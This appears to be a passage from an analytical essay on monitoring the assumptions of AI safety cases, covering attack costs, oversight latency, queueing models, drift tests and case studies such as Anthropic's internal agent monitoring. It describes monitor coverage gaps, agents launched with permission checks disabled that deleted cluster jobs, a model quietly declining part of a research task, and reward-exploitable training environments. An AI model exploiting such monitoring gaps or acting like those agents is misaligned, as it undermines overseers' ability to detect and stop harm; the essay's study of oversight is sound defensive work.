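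The hypothetical company limits each task to 2 million tokens. Someone with 25 free accounts could use 50 million and copy useful notes from one session to the next. The company should therefore track each account's monthly token total and combine the totals of accounts that appear to belong to the same person. If its tests went up to 50 million tokens, it might set the trigger at 40 million. This monitoring depends on recognising people who open several accounts, so it has the same weakness as the assumption that attackers do not return (A₃).

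### When attackers can afford more

A safety case may assume that an attack is possible but too expensive. That assumption can fail even if the company changes nothing, because AI is getting cheaper. The research group Epoch AI studied the cost of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates that this cost has fallen by about 47 per cent per quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year. For example, reaching 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents per question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports that it cost 0.04 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna less than 18 months later.

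Suppose that a dangerous task needs $130,000 of computing when the company tests for it. If the trend carried over, the cost after t years would be

C(t) = 130,000/13ᵗ

This gives a cost of $10,000 after one year and about $770 after two. The earlier example of a misuse case defined novices as people with less than $30,000, and the cost would fall below that amount after about seven months.

The trend may not hold for tasks like planning a crime, because none of the five tests measures anything similar. Even among those tests, the cost fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold for games. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study with a wider spread, in which costs fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.23-fold on another.

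The rate also depends on how new the ability is. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a given score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year at first, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the company has found a dangerous ability that no earlier model had, the cost of reaching it may therefore fall fastest in the first months. The table shows how much the choice of rate matters, assuming each rate stays constant.

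| Yearly fall in cost | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Months until it reaches $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24.5-fold | $5,300 | $220 | 5 to 6 |
| 13-fold | $10,000 | $770 | 7 |
| 4.7-fold | $28,000 | $5,900 | 11 |
| 3.23-fold | $40,000 | $12,500 | 15 |

Even at the slowest of these rates, the assumption would last little more than a year.

Some costs are not for computing. If $30,000 of the $130,000 pays for laboratory equipment, the total after a year at the 13-fold rate is about $37,700 instead of $10,000, and it never falls below $30,000 unless the equipment gets cheaper. Similarly, a reader's comment on Roodman and Bye's article notes that retries, checks and human approval add to the cost of ordinary work. Another comment notes that investors are covering AI companies' losses, so part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy. An attacker benefits from a subsidised price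 while it lasts, but the price could rise again.

The estimate also compares different models over time. In the science example, the cost fell because a cheaper model reached the same score, and the price of o3 itself may not have fallen. If a company keeps its own model and prices unchanged, an attack using its service may therefore cost as much as before. But if its safety case assumes that novices cannot afford such an attack with any AI model, another developer's release can make that assumption false. Cheaper computing or better software also lowers the cost of using an open-weight model, and its developer cannot prevent this.

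The company can monitor this assumption by repeating the test each month with the cheapest models that might succeed and recording the cost. It could set a trigger at $60,000, twice what a novice can spend. At the 13-fold rate, the cost would fall to $60,000 after three and a half months and to $30,000 a little over three months later. If the cost initially fell 75-fold a year, the company would have only a little over eight weeks of warning, so it would need to have its response ready before the cost reached the trigger.

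## Can human oversight still act in time?

When attacks become cheaper, a company may have weeks to react. A person who has to stop an AI agent from deleting files may have minutes. A safety case that relies on people stepping in assumes they can do so before serious harm occurs:

T_detect + T_wait + T_decide + T_effect < T_harm

The left-hand side is the oversight latency, the time from an event that needs human intervention until the intervention takes effect. T_harm is the time from the same event to serious harm. It sets a deadline, like the water tank's longest permitted interval between decisions, and even a correct decision does not help if it takes effect too late.

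| Part | Starts when | Ends when | What to log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The agent does something that needs intervention | A monitor or a person raises an alert | Time of the action and of the alert |
| Waiting | Someone or something raises the alert | A reviewer opens it | Time of opening |
| Decision | The reviewer opens the alert | The reviewer orders an intervention or dismisses the alert | Time and content of the decision |
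| Effect | The reviewer gives the order | The agent and everything it started have stopped | Time of the last action by any of them |

Software can calculate the waiting and decision times from timestamps. Measuring the time to take effect requires more care because an agent may have started other agents or scheduled jobs, which can keep running after the original agent has stopped.

Detection time is the hardest part to measure. A company can calculate it afterwards for the incidents it finds, but the average excludes the incidents it never finds, so detection looks faster than it is. One remedy is to plant harmless test events with known start times. Gradual changes take longer to detect because a statistical monitor needs many observations.

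A company can't measure T_harm, the time an agent takes to cause harm, from the logs of a service that has never had a serious accident. The hypothetical company could estimate it by giving an agent the usual permissions in a sealed copy of the company's systems, telling it to do damage, and timing it. Deleting a database may take seconds, whereas sabotaging a research project may take weeks, so the company has to check the condition separately for each kind of harm.

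### How a queue fails

Suppose the company's reviewers can together clear μ = 100 alerts an hour, and λ alerts arrive. The simplest standard model of a queue, known as M/M/1, assumes that alerts arrive at random and independently of one another. The time to handle one varies randomly around an average of 36 seconds, and the team works through a single queue in order, as if it were one very fast person. The long-run average time from an alert to a decision is then

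W = 1/(μ − λ)

W is the average delay, including both waiting and deciding. It is 6 minutes at 90 alerts an hour and 30 minutes at 98, so about 9 per cent more alerts make the delay five times as long. Above 100 alerts an hour, the backlog and the delay grow without limit.

Suppose the monitor needs 5 minutes to raise an alert, stopping an agent takes 4 minutes, and serious harm follows after 30 minutes. That leaves the reviewers 21 minutes. In this model, the share of alerts that take them longer than t is e^(−(μ − λ)t), with t in hours.

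| Alerts an hour | Average time to a decision | Share that take more than 21 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 minutes | 0.1 per cent |
| 90 | 6 minutes | 3 per cent |
| 95 | 12 minutes | 17 per cent |
| 98 | 30 minutes | 50 per cent |
| 99 | 60 minutes | 70 per cent |

At 95 alerts an hour, the average total latency is 5 + 12 + 4 = 21 minutes, which is below the 30-minute deadline, but about one alert in six still gets a decision too late. The average doesn't show these late decisions, so a safety case should also state what share of alerts must meet the deadline.

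A more realistic model, in which five reviewers share a queue and each clear 20 alerts an hour, gives nearly the same result. The average time from alert to completed review is about 7.6 minutes at 90 alerts an hour and 31.5 minutes at 98. These are long-run averages, and after a rise to 98 the queue would take days to settle. Reviews could miss the deadline much sooner, because a backlog of 35 alerts already means a 21-minute wait.

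Human review can fall behind when capacity falls as well as when load rises. If one of the five reviewers goes home ill, the remaining four clear 80 alerts an hour while 90 arrive. After eight hours, the backlog has grown by 80 alerts, so a new alert waits an extra hour.

The company should therefore monitor the load as a share of capacity (λ/μ) as well as the delay. Between 80 and 90 alerts an hour, the average delay rises by only three minutes, which a manager could easily overlook. A trigger set at 85 per cent of capacity would go off while the average delay is still only four minutes.

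### Boeing's assumption about pilots

The model assumes that the time to handle an alert does not depend on how many arrive. That assumption failed badly for the crews of the Boeing 737 MAX. When Boeing assessed the MCAS function, it assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unintended nose-down command and take "immediate action" to counter it. According to the NTSB, Boeing's assumption followed official guidance, which treated the resulting control forces as lasting for no significant time. Boeing in effect set the decision time in the latency condition close to zero.

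Because of this assumption, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined the safety requirements for the systems supporting MCAS, so an error about how fast people respond affected the design long before any pilot faced the fault.

On the first flight that crashed, MCAS pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The crew corrected it, and about 5 seconds later it pushed again. Later in the flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few. The day before, another crew flying the same aircraft with the same faulty sensor had switched off the stabiliser motor after several such commands and flown on by hand. The two crews' decision times for the same fault were so different that no single assumed time could describe both.

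The second crash shows why the time to take effect needs its own entry in the log. Flight data suggest that the crew switched off the motor, which prevented further commands but left the aircraft out of balance, so the crew had to keep pulling to hold it level. Shortly before impact the motor appears to have been on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more.

The NTSB noted that multiple alerts can increase pilots' workload. It criticised the official guidance for not explaining clearly how to allow for several alerts at once, and called for better methods of checking assumptions about pilots' responses. An AI company would repeat Boeing's mistake if it timed reviewers on a single staged alert when they had nothing else to handle. It could instead hide test alerts among real ones during busy periods and record the slow responses as well as the average.

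### Knight Capital and the cost of each minute

In trading, serious harm can occur within minutes. In the Knight Capital accident, which Barrett and colleagues cite against DeepMind's safety case, faulty code cost the firm over $460 million in 45 minutes, or about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, the firm would still have lost about $50 million before an intervention that took effect after five minutes.

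Hiring faster reviewers would not solve such a problem. The other option is to limit how much damage the system can do while people respond. If H is the largest acceptable loss and L the oversight latency, the permitted rate of loss r must satisfy

r ≤ H/L

Limiting how fast a system can cause harm can give people time to stop it. A firm that can bear a loss of $20 million and needs five minutes to stop its software should cap the software's losses at $4 million a minute. A similar cap could limit how many files an AI agent deletes or emails it sends per minute. Such caps only work for harm that accumulates, and would not prevent a single email from disclosing a secret.

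Under the formula, the cap also depends on the latency L. If reviewers slow down and L doubles, the cap has to halve, even though the agent has not changed.

### Waymo's backlog in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to almost a third of San Francisco and switched off many traffic lights. Waymo had designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but a car would sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm its choice. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) confirms that the power cut caused a spike in these requests and a backlog, and that slow responses sometimes added to congestion. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, most without stalling.

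Even so, according to San Francisco's county transportation authority (SFCTA, 2026), more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, and workers had to retrieve vehicles by hand in at least 63 cases. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. The surge also slowed Waymo's answers on the hotline for emergency services, so the people trying to clear the cars had to wait.

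Fortune (2025) reported that Philip Koopman, the safety engineer behind UL 4600, saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. The cars asked for help when unsure, as their designers intended, but the assumption that somebody would answer promptly failed.

The simple queue model would have missed this danger because it assumes that requests arrive independently, whereas a power cut makes hundreds of cars send the same request at once. For the hypothetical company, a single hour with 300 alerts would leave a backlog of 200, and the last to arrive would wait about two hours. If alerts then returned to 90 an hour, the team would need 20 hours to clear the backlog. At 98 an hour, it would need 100 hours. Spare capacity that looks wasteful on an ordinary day therefore determines how long the team takes to recover from a surge. A common cause, such as a faulty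 update or a website outage, could also make thousands of AI agents misbehave or ask for help at the same time.

Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. Afterwards it began adapting them to its current scale and giving the cars more information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also removes some human checks, so Waymo needs evidence that the cars choose as safely without them.

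Outsiders can't easily check whether the new arrangements suffice. At a hearing in March 2026, the company told city supervisors that it was training hotline staff and setting up a system to handle urgent problems first. But SFCTA reports that it declined to disclose the ratio of remote operators to vehicles or when it would increase its capacity, and without those figures outsiders can't estimate μ.

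### How Anthropic reviews its internal agents

AI developers face the same condition when their own staff use agents. DeepMind's case about scheming relies on such oversight, but Barrett and colleagues found no full account of which mechanisms apply, so nobody can calculate a latency from the case. Anthropic has published more. Its April 2026 report distinguished checks that look for problems afterwards ("asynchronous monitoring") from controls that prevent an action ("blocking interventions").

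The asynchronous part consists mainly of two AI monitors that read records of internal use. In their accounts of the company's August report, thezvi and rud.is give the share of traffic from most internal users that each monitor checks.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning, from the most common agent software | Responses | All |
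| Other responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Responses | 5 per cent |
| Tool use that could have a large impact, from the most common coding agents | Prompts and responses | 25 per cent |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and responses | 0.2 per cent |
| All other traffic | Prompts and responses | 0.02 per cent, inconsistently |

The second monitor also reads everything the first one flags, and about half of the text that common agent software processes reaches it. Coverage is therefore substantial for ordinary coding work and very thin elsewhere. With a random sample of 0.2 per cent, an agent would have to take about 350 harmful actions before the sample had an even chance of including one. According to rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk estimate all occurred in the traffic sampled at that rate.

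Anthropic's staff read about 50 agent records a week, after a filter has screened what the monitors flag. thezvi reports that the filter reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Anthropic therefore keeps the queue short enough for its staff partly by missing real problems. thezvi considers this probably tolerable if the losses are random, but a serious problem if they follow a predictable pattern.

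Detection could become harder for other reasons too. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people monitor models, including by reading their written reasoning, are weakening.

Review after the fact may be fast enough, depending on the harm. In one experiment, Anthropic asked Claude to find new kinds of training data that make models misbehave. The model would improve existing methods but avoided inventing new ones, and staff noticed only three days later, when someone read through the work. A three-day delay may be acceptable for research that takes months, but review that slow would be useless against an agent that is deleting data.

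For faster harms, Anthropic has moved towards blocking actions. Until the summer of 2026, it monitored some high-risk tests in real time but generally ran automated reviews afterwards on only a sample of test records. It then introduced a classifier that detects attempts to break out of a test environment and unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal use of agents based on its frontier models.

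When the classifier works, it blocks the action before a person reviews it, so waiting and decision times no longer affect whether the agent is stopped. The safety case then depends on how reliably the classifier recognises dangerous actions and how often it interrupts harmless work. According to UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitoring can trigger automated safeguards or human review. A safety case should state which of the two it relies on for each harm, since only human review involves a queue.

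In February, Anthropic relied on people to review code before it entered shared codebases. By August, an AI model was reviewing changes to infrastructure code before they took effect, and thezvi infers that people no longer do most of the company's internal code reviews. An automated reviewer can keep up with the volume of code, but evidence about human reviewers does not apply to it.

### A backlog of training environments

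Anthropic has also described a case in which work arrived faster than people could review it. The company trains models in simulated environments, some of which contain flaws that reward cheating. An automated review flagged suspicious environments, and a person had to judge each one. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and problems were appearing faster than it could filter or fix them.

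In April the company stopped all changes to these environments for about a month, which allowed staff to rebuild the review process. During that time it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use and reinstated them only after someone had fixed them. Pausing changes reliably clears a review backlog, but few companies could pause changes to a product their customers use every day.

In some cases, reviewers also wrongly dismissed flagged environments as false alarms, so flawed ones stayed in training for longer. Anthropic does not say that the backlog caused these mistakes, but they show why the decisions need to be checked as well as timed. A reviewer who dismissed every alert within five seconds would have very short decision times but miss every real problem. The company could have a second person re-examine a random sample of dismissals each week, and count each wrong dismissal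 as a missed alert.

### The agent that deleted the jobs

One incident in Anthropic's August report raised no alert, so there was nothing for a human to review or decide on. An employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and neither logging nor automated monitoring covered this employee's use of AI. Old instructions led the agent to start further agents with their permission checks switched off, and these also ran unmonitored. One of them deleted a large number of computing jobs running on the cluster, and according to rud.is, people discovered the incident because of this deletion.

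Detection therefore took at least as long as the harm, so the latency condition had failed before a reviewer could have acted, and doubling the number of reviewers would not have helped. Anthropic was also slow to detect that contractors had obtained an access key. It closed off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but the contractors had been able to access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Detection made up more than 99 per cent of the latency, measured from the start of the problem.

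Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs and made a mistake, but acknowledges that it cannot confirm this because no monitoring record exists. Without a record, nobody can measure how long the agents had been running outside the rules either, which is the figure a safety case would need.

The company says newer blocking controls would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping their permission checks. But its monitoring after the fact still does not cover all employees or all use of clusters with very sensitive resources, according to the report as quoted by thezvi. A useful assumption monitor would check the cluster's own list of running processes for agents that have no matching entry in the monitoring system. The hypothetical company could run this check every minute and treat a single unmatched agent as a failure.

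### Longer runs and automatic approval

A safety case that relies on human oversight becomes weaker as agents work for longer and with fewer approvals. In February 2026, Anthropic described two extremes to show how its estimate of sabotage risk depends on this. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people were heavily involved in reviewing their work, a very serious impact would be very unlikely. If models routinely did significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, such an impact would be "highly plausible", and its likelihood would depend on the models' goals and on monitoring.

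Access has expanded quickly as well. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It argues that better safeguards and training have made failures less likely, while the damage a failure could do keeps growing. Wider access affects the latency condition mainly by shortening T_harm. A ten-minute review that was fast enough for last year's agent may now be too slow, even if the queue has not changed.

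In a test, GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest break-in to the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network took more than five hours. An ordinary agent that worked for five hours and acted every 10 seconds would take 1,800 actions. A person who spent 20 seconds considering each would need 10 hours to approve them all. Having a person approve every action would make the agent much slower, so users have a strong reason to let software approve actions automatically.

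Automatic approval needs to be measured separately, because data on delegation, such as those in the Anthropic Economic Index, are a poor guide to how common it is. A business can delegate a whole task and still check each payment, or it can collaborate closely with an agent that changes files without asking.

The hypothetical company could record, for each agent, the longest stretch without a human check and the share of actions that ran without approval. It should count reversible and irreversible actions separately. If an agent reads 990 files and deletes 10, and 99 per cent of these actions ran without approval, a person could have considered all of the deletions or none of them.

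A record of approval doesn't prove that the user considered the request. If the company's tests showed that people need at least 15 seconds to understand a request to delete files, and half of all approvals now come within two seconds, users are probably clicking without reading. The company could also occasionally insert a test request that is harmless if approved but that a careful user should refuse. If most users approve it, the company can no longer count their approval as oversight in the safety case, regardless of how long they take to respond.

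## How well, and how quickly, do statistical tests detect drift?

Suppose 45 per cent of approvals came within two seconds last month and 50 per cent did this month. Users may have become less careful, or the figures may differ by chance. Many assumptions in a safety case concern rates like this one, and to monitor them a company has to tell real changes from noise soon enough to act. The detection delay is the time, or the number of observations, between a change and the alarm it causes.

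### What can change

Drift can occur in what people ask, what counts as a correct answer, or the system that answers. In the table, X is an input, Y is the correct output for it, and f is the system that users reach. The examples are invented.

| What changes | Symbol | Example for the chatbot | What a test needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inputs | P(X) | Thousands of students start using it for homework | Records of old and new inputs |
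| The relation between inputs and correct outputs | P(Y given X) | Someone publishes most of a dangerous recipe, so a once harmless answer now supplies the missing step | Fresh judgements of which answers are correct |
| The served model | f | A fault sends some requests to a misconfigured server | Answers to the same prompts before and after |

A change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs is the hardest kind of drift to detect. In the recipe example, users ask the same questions and the chatbot gives the same answers, so comparing this month's logs with last month's would not show the change. To detect it, someone has to grade the answers again, knowing what has been published since.

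### Comparing two samples

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of observations could have come from the same source. Suppose 450 of 1,000 approvals were fast last month and 500 of 1,000 were fast this month. A program pools all 2,000, splits them at random into two groups of 1,000, and repeats this many times. Only about 3 per cent of the splits produce a gap of 50 or more fast approvals, so chance is a poor explanation. If there were only 100 approvals a month, with 45 fast last month and 50 this month, more than half of the splits would produce a gap of 5 or more, and the test would give no evidence of drift.

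By convention, a difference is "significant" if chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5 per cent of the time. A test that uses this threshold raises a false alarm in about 5 per cent of cases where nothing has changed. Its power is the share of real changes it detects.

Comparing conversations or images is harder than comparing percentages, because they can differ in many ways. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared ways of reducing images to a few numbers before testing them. They used two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of small photographs, and simulated drift by adding noise to some images, rotating some or removing most examples of one category. The best method overall ran each image through an ordinary classifier, which estimated a probability for each of ten categories, and then tested each category's probabilities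 separately. Ten tests give ten chances of a false alarm, so each has to meet a stricter significance threshold of 0.5 per cent instead of 5.

The table shows how often this method detected shifts of different strengths.

| Strength of shift | 10 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0% | 14% | 40% | 54% |
| Medium | 14% | 38% | 66% | 76% |
| Large | 32% | 82% | 96% | 100% |

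Detection also depended on the share of images altered. With 1,000 images, the method detected 84 per cent of shifts that affected every image but only 54 per cent of shifts that affected one in ten. Attackers may be far rarer than that, at one in 100,000 of a chatbot's users. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that looking for individual outliers may work better when few examples are abnormal. They also warn that their approach does not defend against a determined adversary, who can change inputs without changing the few numbers that summarise them.

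These experiments are old and used simple images, so the percentages do not apply to conversations with a language model. Detection there still depends on sample size and the strength of the shift, because that dependence comes from the statistics of sampling.

### Significant but harmless, harmful but invisible

With enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter. If the company compared a million approvals from each month, a rise from 45.0 to 45.2 per cent would be statistically significant, but it would hardly change anyone's view of how carefully users read.

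Rabanser and colleagues found harmless shifts in real datasets. In one case, they trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from one half of a circle around each object, then evaluated it on photographs taken from the other half. The statistical test correctly detected a difference between the two sets, but the classifier was as accurate as before. They also found a harmless shift in the original handwritten digits, whose division into training and test images was supposed to be random. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, and a difference as large as the one they measured would occur by chance less than once in a billion times.

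To tell harmful shifts from harmless ones, they trained a second classifier to distinguish old images from new ones, then checked the original classifier's accuracy on the images that looked most clearly new. Somebody still has to supply the correct answers, but for only 0.1% to 1% of the full sample. The chatbot company could similarly have staff grade the few hundred conversations that least resemble last month's.

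Tests can also miss a harmful change because it is too rare to appear in the sample. For example, if there is a single new weapons project among millions of conversations, the new sample usually won't include it and will look like the old one.

### Chest X-rays during COVID-19

COVID-19 gave researchers a case of drift with a known start date. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a three-site hospital system in Ontario, Canada. A model checked each X-ray for 14 kinds of abnormality. From March 2020, radiologists could see that a previously uncommon pattern of cloudy patches in both lungs had become frequent and that patients with other illnesses were staying away.

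Tracking the model's accuracy did not reveal the shift. Its average ranking score, the probability that it rates a random image with an abnormality above a random image without one, stayed about level through the first wave. A two-sample test on the images and the model's outputs detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay. Some delay was inevitable because each test compared 500 images from one period of about 30 days with 500 from another, with a 30-day gap between the periods. When few patients came, the researchers had to extend the periods to get enough images.

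A steady score doesn't prove that the shift was harmless. The score covered only the 14 abnormalities the model was trained to detect, so it could not show whether the model recognised the new disease. The model was also scored against labels that a program had extracted from radiologists' reports, and Kore and colleagues warn that drift can affect such automatic labels too.

A score can also stay steady while performance falls if the test sample no longer matches the people the model is used on. Suppose a model errs on 10 per cent of men and 20 per cent of women, and a hospital checks it every month on 90 men and 10 women because those were once the proportions among its patients. The check finds 11 errors in 100 cases. If the proportions among patients reverse, the true error rate rises to 19 per cent, but the check still finds 11 errors. An AI company that grades its chatbot on a fixed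 set of questions can miss a fall in performance in the same way when its users change. ChatGPT's users changed a good deal within 18 months.

Kore and colleagues also created artificial shifts by adding patients of one kind to a sample. With 4,000 images in each sample, the combined test detected the shift when added patients aged 18 to 35 made up 5 per cent of the sample. For patients over 65, it took 30 per cent, and they could not explain the difference. For male patients it took 40 per cent, and with only 500 images the test detected nothing even at 50 per cent. A large hospital may take 4,000 X-rays in days and a small one in months, so the same test can detect a shift sooner at the large hospital. Sensitivity to one kind of change is also a poor guide to sensitivity to another, so a safety case would have to report the test's sensitivity to the particular change that threatens its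 assumption.

### Is the interface serving the model it names?

A change in the served model is easier to test for, because the tester controls the inputs. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a test for customers who reach a model through another company's interface. That company may store the model's parameters at lower precision to save money, or add a hidden watermark to its text, without telling anyone.

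The tester sends the same prompts to the interface and to a trusted copy of the model, several times each, because a language model gives varying answers. The test then measures how alike two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token. If P is the trusted copy, Q the interface and s the similarity of two answers, the distance between them is

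E[s(P, P′)] + E[s(Q, Q′)] − 2·E[s(P, Q)]

E means the average, P′ is another answer from the same source as P, and Q′ is another answer from the same source as Q. If both sources run the same model, answers from different sources are as similar on average as answers from the same source, so the average distance is zero. Randomly reshuffling the answers between the two sources can show how large a distance chance would produce.

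In simulations with 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent against lower precision and watermarks, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. It also usually detected further training, even after a single pass through 1,000 examples. It detected training on computer code from changes in how a model continued Wikipedia passages, so a fixed set of prompts can reveal a change that its designers did not anticipate.

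In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial interfaces from nine providers, all offering versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from the models Meta had released, whereas fewer than one would be expected to differ by chance at the strict threshold they used. Some differed about as much as if the provider had substituted another company's model.

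A detected difference is not necessarily a decline. On a set of programming problems, the distance explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how far two sources differed in accuracy. A pass is also weaker than it looks. One provider, Together.ai, had disclosed that it stored models at lower precision, but all of its interfaces passed. (Liang is one of its founders, which the paper discloses.)

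*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to newer models and to "shadow" interfaces, unofficial services that claim to provide well-known models. It covered three providers and eight model configurations. The prompts were mathematics questions, science questions and two collections of harmful requests. One provider's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed from OpenAI's on the mathematics and science questions. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a provider serves the right model, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample.

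For a safety case, the choice of prompts matters as much as the statistics. If the argument relies on refusals, the company should include dangerous requests among the prompts, since a model might answer ordinary prompts as before but refuse less often. The company should also compare each day's answers with a saved set from the version it tested, because comparing them only with the previous day's answers can miss a slow change.

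### Three faults that evaluations missed

In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently lowered the quality of Claude's answers. The faults sent some requests to the wrong servers, put odd characters or broken code in some answers, and made the system pick lower-quality responses too often, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*. Anthropic's routine evaluations missed the problem, and users complained. The decline looked like ordinary variation at first, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

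The programmer Simon Willison quotes the dates from Anthropic's notice (Willison (2025), in *Anthropic status*). One fault affected a small percentage of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, and grew worse from 29 August. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September, so for over a week users of Sonnet 4 could encounter either fault. On 12 September, a week after the fixes, Anthropic was still adding affected models to its incident report, *Model output quality* (2025).

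An evaluation can miss a fault of this size. As a rough example, suppose a fault spoils 1 per cent of answers, and the company tests the model on 1,000 questions, of which it normally answers 80 per cent correctly. If every spoiled answer is wrong, the expected score falls from 80 to 79.2 per cent. Chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points from one run to the next, so the drop would be hard to notice. Yet at a million requests a day, the fault would spoil 10,000 answers daily. To see the drop clearly, the company would need something like 100,000 questions, and it would have to send them through the same servers as users' requests.

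These faults lowered quality, and nothing indicates that they made Claude dangerous. But a similar fault could affect a refusal or a filter, and a digital fingerprint of the model's parameters would not reveal it if the fault lay only in the system that runs the model.

A later case shows that even a test of the served model can miss changes if it uses a different interface from the affected users. In March and April 2026, Anthropic made three changes to its coding tool, Claude Code. It altered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a way of saving computation that dropped the model's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to be less wordy. Complaints about quality went on for six weeks. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected a different part of the traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different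 symptoms. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) explains that the developer interface was unaffected throughout, so sending identical prompts through it every night would not have revealed the changes.

### Checking every day without constant false alarms

A company that monitors an assumption tests it repeatedly. If it runs a test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate every day for 100 days, and nothing changes, it should expect five false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. Staff who investigate a false alarm every three weeks may stop taking alarms seriously. Sequential methods avoid this by limiting the chance of any false alarm over the whole monitoring period.

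The best-known is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for inspecting factory output. It keeps a running score of the evidence that something has changed:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + ln(P₁(xₜ)/P₀(xₜ)))

Here xₜ is the latest observation, P₀ is its probability if nothing has changed, and P₁ is its probability after the change that the company wants to detect. Observations that are more likely after the change raise the score, and the others lower it. The score never falls below zero, so a long period without change can't push it so low that a later change takes longer to detect. The company raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold h. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but delays detection.

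CUSUM limits the average rate of false alarms, but it will eventually raise one if it runs for long enough. Other sequential methods limit the chance of ever raising one. They work like a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed, and the bets are fair if that claim is true. The monitor starts with one unit of play money and stakes it on each new observation. If nothing has changed, the chance that the money ever grows a hundredfold is at most 1 per cent, however often anyone checks, so the company can raise an alarm at 100 units.

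A betting test that limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm can be slow to detect a change that comes late. Suppose the monitor bets on flagged conversations doubling from 1 to 2 per 10,000, at a million conversations a day. Over 100 days without a change, it loses nearly all its notional money, and after the doubling it would need almost 80 days just to win it back. Starting a new bet each day and adding up the winnings avoids this delay, but then the guarantee covers only the average time between false alarms.

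All these calculations assume that observations are independent, but conversations are not. One person who sends dozens of suspicious messages in an evening can look like a change in the whole population. Counting flagged accounts instead of flagged conversations would help. Rabanser and colleagues left correlation between neighbouring observations in continuous data as an open problem.

### How long it takes to notice a doubling

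Suppose the chatbot's assistant normally flags 1 conversation in 10,000, and the rate doubles. The company will accept one false alarm per 100 million conversations on average.

A flagged conversation is twice as likely after the change, so it adds ln 2, or about 0.693, to the CUSUM score. An unflagged conversation is very slightly less likely and subtracts about 0.0001. Over 10,000 conversations, the score therefore changes on average by

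- 1 × 0.693 − 1 = −0.307 before the doubling
- 2 × 0.693 − 1 = +0.386 after it

Before the doubling, the score keeps sinking back to zero. Afterwards it climbs by D = 0.0000386 per conversation.

The threshold comes from a simple bound. If nothing has changed, the evidence counted from any given conversation onwards has at most a 1 in γ chance of ever favouring a change by γ to 1. Setting γ to 100 million gives a threshold of h = ln(100,000,000), or about 18.4. The standard approximation for the delay is the height of the threshold divided by the speed of the climb:

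delay ≈ ln γ / D = 18.4 / 0.0000386 ≈ 480,000 conversations

By then the assistant has flagged about 95 conversations instead of the expected 48. Reaching this point takes half a day for a service with a million conversations a day and three months for one with 5,000.

The table applies the same formula to other changes, with the score adapted to each.

| Change in rate | Conversations before alarm | At 1 million a day | At 5,000 a day |
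|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 per 10,000 | 13,000 | 19 minutes | 3 days |
| 1 to 2 per 10,000 | 480,000 | Half a day | 3 months |
| 1 to 1.1 per 10,000 | 38 million | 5 weeks | 21 years |
| 1 to 2 per million | 48 million | 7 weeks | 26 years |

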